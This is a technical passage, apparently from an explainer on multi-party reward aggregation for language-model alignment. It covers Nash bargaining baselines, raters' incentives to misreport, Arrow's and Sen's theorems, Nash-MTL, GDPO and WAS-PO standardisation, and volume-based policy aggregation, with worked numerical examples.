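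The developer can also use the core inequality to decide when to stop. At the solution, no option has a weighted score above n, the number of parties. Before that, the highest score minus n is an upper limit on how far the logarithm of the product is below its maximum. At (4.67, 6.67), B scores 2.49, so the limit is 0.49, and the actual shortfall is 0.43. For a language model, finding the option with the highest score requires a training run, and an imperfect run makes the limit unreliable.

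Nuoya Xiong and Aarti Singh's *Projection Optimization* (2025) also replaces a non-linear combination of rewards with a series of weighted sums, each of which ordinary training methods can optimize.

The product of average rewards is easier to maximise when the program can list every state and action. Each average is then a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so maximising the sum of the averages' logarithms, which also maximises their product, is a convex problem. The problem is no longer convex when the policy is a neural network, but that is also true with a single reward. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zimeng Fan and colleagues proved that maximising a different objective, expected Nash welfare, is computationally intractable, even approximately and even when the program can list every state and action.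 Expected Nash welfare combines the parties' total rewards within each run and then averages over runs.

### What a group can gain by misreporting

Better computation doesn't help if the groups provide false information. When gains are multiplied, a group doesn't benefit from exaggerating all its rewards by the same factor, but it does benefit from claiming a better baseline. In the running example, if the first party claims a baseline of 9 instead of 0, it gets 9.5 instead of 6. As the claimed baseline approaches 10, the outcome approaches A.

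The second party can do the same. If it claims 8 while the first party honestly reports 0, the solution is (3, 9). The first party can then claim slightly less than 6, which brings the outcome back close to B. If the claims are too high for any policy to meet, the Nash solution doesn't exist. Such a contest could end near almost any Pareto-optimal outcome, depending on who commits to a high claim first.

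If a developer calculates baselines from reward models, groups don't claim their baselines directly, but they can still influence the models. If d is the reference policy, a group benefits from pretending to like that policy's responses. If d is each party's worst outcome, a group benefits from hiding how bad that outcome is. In the earlier example of dangerous advice, a group that reported the full harm got an average reward of 5, and would have got 6 by concealing the harm. The incentive to hide harm is especially bad because developers need to know about it.

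Groups can also misreport their rewards for outcomes that fall between their best and worst. Suppose the first group still reports 10 for A and 0 for C, but understates its reward for B, the compromise.

| Reported reward for B | Nash solution from the reports | True average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | B | (6, 8) |
| 3 | 29% A, 71% B | (7.14, 5.71) |
| 2.1 | 37% A, 63% B | (7.47, 5.06) |
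| 1 | 50% A, 50% C | (5, 5) |

Understating the value of B helps a group until the reported value falls below 2. Below that, a mixture of A and C appears better than B for both groups, and the lie backfires. A group therefore needs to know the other group's preferences fairly well to manipulate the result safely. A single rater among thousands has little influence, but an organised group could coordinate its answers.

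Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues studied such manipulation in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. They showed that existing methods, including ones designed for diverse preferences, are not strategyproof. Zhong and colleagues cite this work and accept that their own rule "need not be strategyproof".

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any method that completely prevents manipulation (a strategyproof method) achieves only about 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Letting a randomly drawn rater choose the policy is strategyproof, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn. If rewards are non-negative, every rater gets at least 1/k of their best reward, so total welfare is at least 1/k of its maximum.

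They also propose a compromise that combines cautious estimates with the median of the raters' fitted rewards. A few extreme raters can't move a median far. Under certain conditions on the data, the method becomes nearly strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. A median makes sense within a group whose members broadly agree, but a median across groups would tend to follow the majority. A developer could therefore use medians to estimate each group's reward and then multiply the groups' gains. This protects against individual raters who lie, but not against a group whose members all give the same false answers.

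A developer can make coordinated lying harder by choosing raters at random instead of accepting volunteers, and by fixing the baseline policy before collecting comparisons. Having some raters judge the baseline's responses and others judge the candidate's would make it harder for any one rater to inflate the baseline, as long as the developer still trains one reward model on both sets of comparisons.

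## Can the choice of a zero point be avoided?

A developer can avoid choosing a disagreement point by using a rule that ignores the zero of each reward as well as its unit. A theorem from 1970 shows that any such rule must either let one party decide everything or use something besides the parties' rewards for the two policies it compares.

### Two rewards carry only an order

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a common ranking meets a few modest conditions, unless one person dictates the result. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that knowing how much each person values each option doesn't help if the values have no common unit or zero. For a finite number of parties and at least three policies, the conditions are:

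- The rule puts all the policies in order, with ties allowed, whatever the parties' average rewards are.
- If every party prefers one policy to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The order of two policies depends only on the parties' average rewards for those two.
- Multiplying one party's reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the ranking.

Only a dictatorship meets all four. Whenever the dictator prefers one policy to another, the rule ranks it higher, whatever the other parties want.

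The last two conditions together discard almost everything about the rewards. Suppose one party values A at 10 and B at 6. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 4 turns these values into 1 and 0. If another party values A at 100 and B at 99.9, multiplying by 10 and subtracting 999 also gives 1 and 0. The rule must therefore treat a strong preference and a faint one alike. It can use only how each party ranks the two policies, so Arrow's theorem applies.

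In the running example, the first party ranks the policies A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. Suppose the rule places the compromise, B, above A. Now suppose the first party instead ranks them A, C, B. Neither party has changed how it ranks A against B, so the rule still places B above A. Both parties now prefer C to B, so the rule places C above B and therefore above A.

Now suppose the first party still ranks them A, B, C, but the second ranks them C, A, B. The parties disagree about A and C as before, so C stays above A. Both prefer A to B, so A is above B, and C is therefore above B too. The parties disagree about B and C in the same way in the original example, so the rule must also place C above B there. This puts the second party's favourite first, so B can't come first. Placing A above B in the original example would put the first party's favourite first by the same reasoning,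 and a tie between the two leads to a contradiction.

The Nash solution avoids the problem because it breaks the third condition. It compares two policies using their rewards and the rewards at a third outcome, d. For each party, these three values determine the ratio of the two policies' gains over d, which stays the same when the unit or zero of the party's rewards changes. With d = (0, 0), B gives the first party 60% of the gain that A does, and this remains true if we rescale and shift all three values together. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses the ideal point, which supplies a unit for each party.

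A rule that doesn't use a chosen zero point d needs something else in its place. Recent methods have used the current model, each party's favourite outcome, the spread of sampled responses or the set of all possible policies.

### Bargaining over each training step

Nash-MTL, the multi-task method of Navon and colleagues, avoids a fixed d by bargaining over each training step, with "no update" as the disagreement point. Let g_i be the gradient of V_i, which lists how fast the party's average reward rises with each model parameter. A small parameter change Δ raises V_i by about g_i·Δ (the sum of the products of matching entries), and this is the party's gain. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient, so it doesn't affect the gain.

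Among all changes up to a fixed length, the method looks for the one with the largest product of gains, or equivalently the largest value of

log(g_1·Δ) + … + log(g_n·Δ).

The derivative of this sum with respect to Δ is

g_1/(g_1·Δ) + … + g_n/(g_n·Δ).

If a direction helps everyone, going further in it helps more, so the best change has the maximum length. The derivative must then point in the same direction as Δ, because otherwise turning Δ slightly would increase the product. Apart from its length, the update is therefore

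Δ = α_1·g_1 + … + α_n·g_n, with α_i = 1/(g_i·Δ).

Let G be the table of inner products g_i·g_j. Then g_i·Δ is the i-th entry of Gα, and the weights have to satisfy

α_i (Gα)_i = 1 for every i.

Multiplying reward i by k multiplies g_i by k and divides α_i by k, so the term α_i·g_i and the update stay the same.

With two rewards, the equations make α_1 times the length of g_1 equal to α_2 times the length of g_2, so the method just divides each gradient by its length and adds the results. With three or more, it also takes account of how the gradients overlap. Suppose two rewards have almost the same gradient and a third has one perpendicular to theirs. Adding gradients of equal length would give the shared direction twice the weight of the third. Nash-MTL reduces this to about 1.4 times, so near-duplicate rewards still get extra weight, but less of it.

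Dividing a gradient by its length causes a problem when the reward has nearly stopped changing. The true gradient is then close to zero, so an estimate from samples is mostly noise, and the division scales that noise up to unit length.

### The end of the path depends on its start

Training stops when no small change helps every party. At such a point, called Pareto-stationary, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Navon and colleagues prove that their method approaches a Pareto-stationary point under certain assumptions, including that the gradients are linearly independent until then. If every loss is convex, the point is also Pareto-optimal. But there are usually many Pareto-stationary points, and the theorems don't determine which one the method reaches.

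A simplified version of the running example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has two parameters, one for each party, and raising a party's parameter by one unit adds one point to that party's average reward without affecting the other's. Each step of Nash-MTL gives both parties the same number of points until the model reaches the Pareto-optimal edge. The table compares the result with that of a single Nash bargain using the starting model as d.

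| Starting model | Many small bargains | One bargain over the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6.67, 6.67) | (6, 8) |
| (5, 0) | (8.33, 3.33) | (7.5, 5) |
| (0, 5) | (3.75, 8.75) | (6, 8) |

The starting model matters at least as much as it would if it were an explicit disagreement point. Each intermediate model also becomes the baseline for the next step, so anything that changes an intermediate model can change the final one.

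The parameters' units matter too, because the method limits the length of Δ. Suppose we redefine the first parameter so that raising it by a unit adds ten points instead of one. Starting from (0, 0), the first party now gains ten points for every point the second gains, and training ends at (9.52, 0.95), even though the rewards and the available policies are the same as before. The result of Nash-MTL therefore depends on how the network represents a policy, although it doesn't depend on the units of the rewards.

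The method also needs a separate gradient for each reward. Navon and colleagues trained a simulated robot on ten tasks, such as opening a window. Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for ten separately trained models and 49% for a shared model trained in the ordinary way. Each training episode took 40.7 seconds instead of 7.3. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps reduced this to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87%.

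### Nash-MTL on language models

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) adapts Nash-MTL to language models and compares it with eight other existing methods and one of Lu and Jiang's own. In their mathematics test, a response could earn points for a correct answer, for clearly laid-out steps and for being shorter than the average response so far. They looked for interference, which they define as a substantial fall in one objective from its peak while another improves.

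The choice of model mattered more than the way of combining rewards. With GRPO, Nash-MTL showed interference on both versions of a small Qwen2.5 model, with accuracy the objective that fell. Nearly all the other methods had the same problem. On a small Qwen3 model, only one of the ten methods showed interference. With REINFORCE++, the algorithm used in the main experiments, Nash-MTL similarly lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from its peak on each Qwen2.5 model, but improved all three objectives on Qwen3.

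Another test, run only with REINFORCE++, used prompts with instructions that a program can check. The table gives the final scores as the average ± standard deviation of three runs.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |

"Helpfulness" was the number of words, up to 150, so it directly opposed conciseness. It varied about ten times as much between runs with Nash-MTL as with the sum. We would expect this if small differences early in training lead to different end points, but three runs are too few to establish the cause.

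These experiments are a weak test of insensitivity to units, because every reward already lay between 0 and 1. Bargaining may also have added little. Lu and Jiang found that the objectives' gradients became nearly perpendicular as training continued on three models. If the same happened under Nash-MTL, the method did little more than divide each gradient by its length.

Equal units also don't make the objectives equally easy to satisfy. A Qwen2.5 model reached 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained on the sum of all three rewards. In the second case, training shortened its responses from 989 tokens to about 113.

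### Asking only for directions

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, go further and discard the sizes of the gradients from the start. In their setting, a mediator seeking a compromise can learn only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate these directions by suggesting small changes and asking whether each party prefers them, so nobody has to put a number on an outcome.

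They prove that knowing only the direction in which each party wants to move isn't always enough to find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Let x be a proposal between 0 and 1. The first party's loss is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and each would have a loss of 1 if the talks failed. Both solutions are at x = 0.5. If the first party's loss is x⁴ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. With either loss, the first party always wants to move towards 0 and the second towards 1, so a mediator who sees only these directions can't tell the two problems apart.

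Adding the directions doesn't work either. The two parties pull with equal force in opposite ways, so the proposal stays wherever it starts. (Nash-MTL would also stop there, since with two rewards it adds gradients of equal length.) Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each party's direction by the distance to its favourite outcome. If u_i(x) is the direction, with length 1, and x_i* is the favourite, the next proposal is

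x + s·(|x − x_1*|·u_1(x) + … + |x − x_n*|·u_n(x)),

where s is the step size. In the example, the first party pulls towards 0 with force x and the second towards 1 with force 1 − x. Starting at 0.2 with s = 0.25, the proposal moves to 0.35, then to 0.425, and approaches 0.5.

This rule can stop only at Pareto-stationary points. If the parties' costs are smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a minimum amount of curvature), the proposals approach the set of possible stopping points from any start. The rule treats the parties symmetrically and, under somewhat stronger conditions, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also gives the same result after any increasing transformation of a party's cost, such as replacing x² with x⁴.

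Gupta and colleagues tested the rule on arranging several agents in a formation and on choosing a stock portfolio for several parties, and they report that the results supported the theory. Neither problem resembles training a language model, where applying the rule would be difficult for several reasons.

Distance now serves as the common unit. If each party's loss depends only on how far the proposal is from its favourite, each party's direction points straight at its favourite and the rule chooses the average of the favourites. This is a reasonable compromise for outcomes that have a natural distance, such as positions in a room. The distance between two neural networks' parameters means much less, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its answers, so two models can be far apart and behave identically. The developer would also need to train a favourite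 model for each party, as for the ideal point.

Protection against increasing transformations is also limited when V_i is an average reward. It covers transformations of V_i itself, but a badly scaled reward model transforms each response's reward before averaging. This can change which of two policies has the higher average, so the party's preferred direction may reverse.

### Standardising each reward before adding

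The most practical method samples several responses to a prompt and uses them to set the scale. It standardises each reward separately before adding them, as in the MO-GRPO translation tests, instead of standardising the total as GRPO does. GDPO, which Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, also does this, then standardises the total over a batch of prompts.

Changing a reward's unit or adding a constant for each prompt has almost no effect on the standardised values. The small number that prevents division by zero matters only when a reward barely varies. GDPO also preserves differences that GRPO loses by adding the rewards before standardising them. In a group of two responses, where one fails two checks and the other passes one of them, GRPO gives signals of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both checks, GRPO gives the same signals, but GDPO's are twice as large before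 its final standardisation.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, if we treat the standard deviations as fixed during a step, GDPO optimises a weighted sum of rewards in which reward i has weight w_i/σ_i(x) for prompt x. The developer chooses w_i, and σ_i(x) is the reward's standard deviation among the sampled responses. The ratio w_i/σ_i(x) changes as the policy changes. A reward that hardly varies among the responses receives a large weight, and one that doesn't vary at all drops out of the sum.

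This can magnify trivial differences. Suppose four responses receive accuracy scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and length scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73.

| Response | Standardised accuracy | Standardised length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.50 | −1.16 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 1.16 | 0.66 |

A wrong answer gets the strongest encouragement because it scores 0.03 more for length than the correct one. If the developer had added the raw scores first, the correct answer would have had the highest total by a wide margin. Ignoring units also discards the information that such a small difference may not matter.

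When a group contains only two different responses and the parties disagree about them, standardising keeps only each party's ranking. For responses A and B from the running example, the second party's standardised rewards are the first party's with the signs reversed. With equal weights, the rewards cancel and the model learns nothing from the group. With unequal weights, the party with the larger weight prevails, however strongly the other feels. This is the problem behind Sen's theorem, and only a third kind of response in the group can show how strong a preference is.

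Group size also matters. If a single response fails a pass/fail check, the standard deviation is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.25 in a group of sixteen, so the check has twice the weight in the larger group. A larger group is also more likely to contain a rare failure. If responses fail 1% of the time, 4% of groups of four contain a failure, compared with 15% of groups of sixteen.

### What standardising did in practice

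Olaleye and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model to call software functions. They used two, three or four rewards, starting with accuracy and correct format and then adding length and structure. The training reward below is the weighted sum of the raw rewards, averaged over the whole run, so it can't be compared across rows. Test accuracy is the average accuracy score on new prompts.

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GRPO | Training reward, GDPO | Test accuracy, GRPO | Test accuracy, GDPO |
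|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 0.519 | 0.516 |

With three and four rewards, GDPO achieved a higher weighted sum than GRPO, even though GRPO trains on that sum. This suggests that standardising each reward made training easier, but it shows little about fairness between objectives. The gains in test accuracy were less convincing. The only large gain was with three rewards, where GRPO's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The four-reward accuracies come from only two runs per method.

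With two rewards, GDPO's training reward rose from 0.986 with groups of four to 1.003 with groups of eight and 1.011 with groups of sixteen. Larger groups also gave the model more responses to learn from at each step, so the improvement may not have come from better estimates of the mean and spread.

Correlated rewards are a further problem, because adding standardised rewards counts what they have in common more than once. In these tests, the rewards tended to rise and fall together because a response with no points for accuracy got none for anything else. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this correlation with WAS-PO, which transforms the rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them, a step known as whitening. WAS-PO raised the training reward further, to 1.130 with three rewards and 1.306 with four, but didn't improve test accuracy.

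Whitening can even train the model to lower a reward. With two rewards whose weights are a and b, where a is larger than b, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

2ab/(a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics test with these weights, the correlation between accuracy and format was about 0.98 early in training. The average format score then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as accuracy rose. Under GDPO, both scores rose.

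WAS-PO also calculates each mean and standard deviation over the whole batch instead of separately for each prompt. For rewards learned from comparisons, this makes the result depend again on the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose a reward's standard deviation is 1 among responses to the same prompt, but the constants for different prompts have a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation over the batch is then about 3.2, so the reward gets less than a third of the weight it would get without those constants. Standardising within each prompt avoids this, but it estimates the spread from only a few responses.

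### Counting the policies a party likes less

The last method ignores reward sizes and scores a policy by how many of the possible policies a party likes less. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, observe that voting rules could then combine the parties' rankings. Since policies can mix actions in any proportion, there are infinitely many of them, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a geometric shape with flat sides, and a policy's score for a party is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies the party likes less.

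If A, B and C are the only three responses to a single prompt, each policy is a set of three probabilities, and the policies fill a triangle. A policy's score for a party is the share of the triangle that the party likes less. B scores 60% for the first party and 80% for the second, while A and C each score 100% for one party and 0% for the other. Borda count, a voting rule that adds up these scores, chooses B with a total of 140%. Another rule, which makes the lowest score as high as possible, chooses a policy with average rewards of (6.35, 7.30), which each party prefers to two thirds of all policies. Changing the unit or zero of a party's rewards doesn't affect these results, because it doesn't change the party's order of the policies.

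Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a fairness standard called the proportional veto core, under which a group with a given share of the parties can veto the same share of the policies. The parties can meet it by taking turns removing the policies they like least. If two parties each remove about half the original volume, the outcome in the example is close to (5.48, 8.17) when the first party starts and close to (6.84, 6.32) when the second does. The standard limits the range of outcomes but does not select a single one.

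Volumes depend on which responses the developer considers possible. Suppose we add a paraphrase of A that both parties value as they value A. No new average rewards become available, but policies that the first party likes and the second dislikes now make up more of the volume. The scores for B change from 60% and 80% to 36% and 96%, and the rule that maximises the lowest score now selects (7.35, 5.31) instead of (6.35, 7.30). The outcome now depends on the list of possible responses instead of on the choice of zero and unit, and a party could gain by adding paraphrases of its favourite.

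The computation is also hard. Randomised algorithms can approximate the volume of such a shape in a time that grows only as a power of the number of dimensions, which is feasible for small decision problems. Some of the voting rules are still hard to compute, and Alamdari and colleagues compute them with mixed integer programming, a general technique for problems with yes-or-no choices. A language model would need a dimension for every possible response to every prompt.

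Even with unlimited computing power, volume would be a poor measure for language models. Almost all possible texts are gibberish, so a policy drawn uniformly at random from the whole space would produce gibberish nearly all the time, and every usable model would score close to 100% for every party. A developer could compare only usable models, but would then have to decide which to include and how much each should count.
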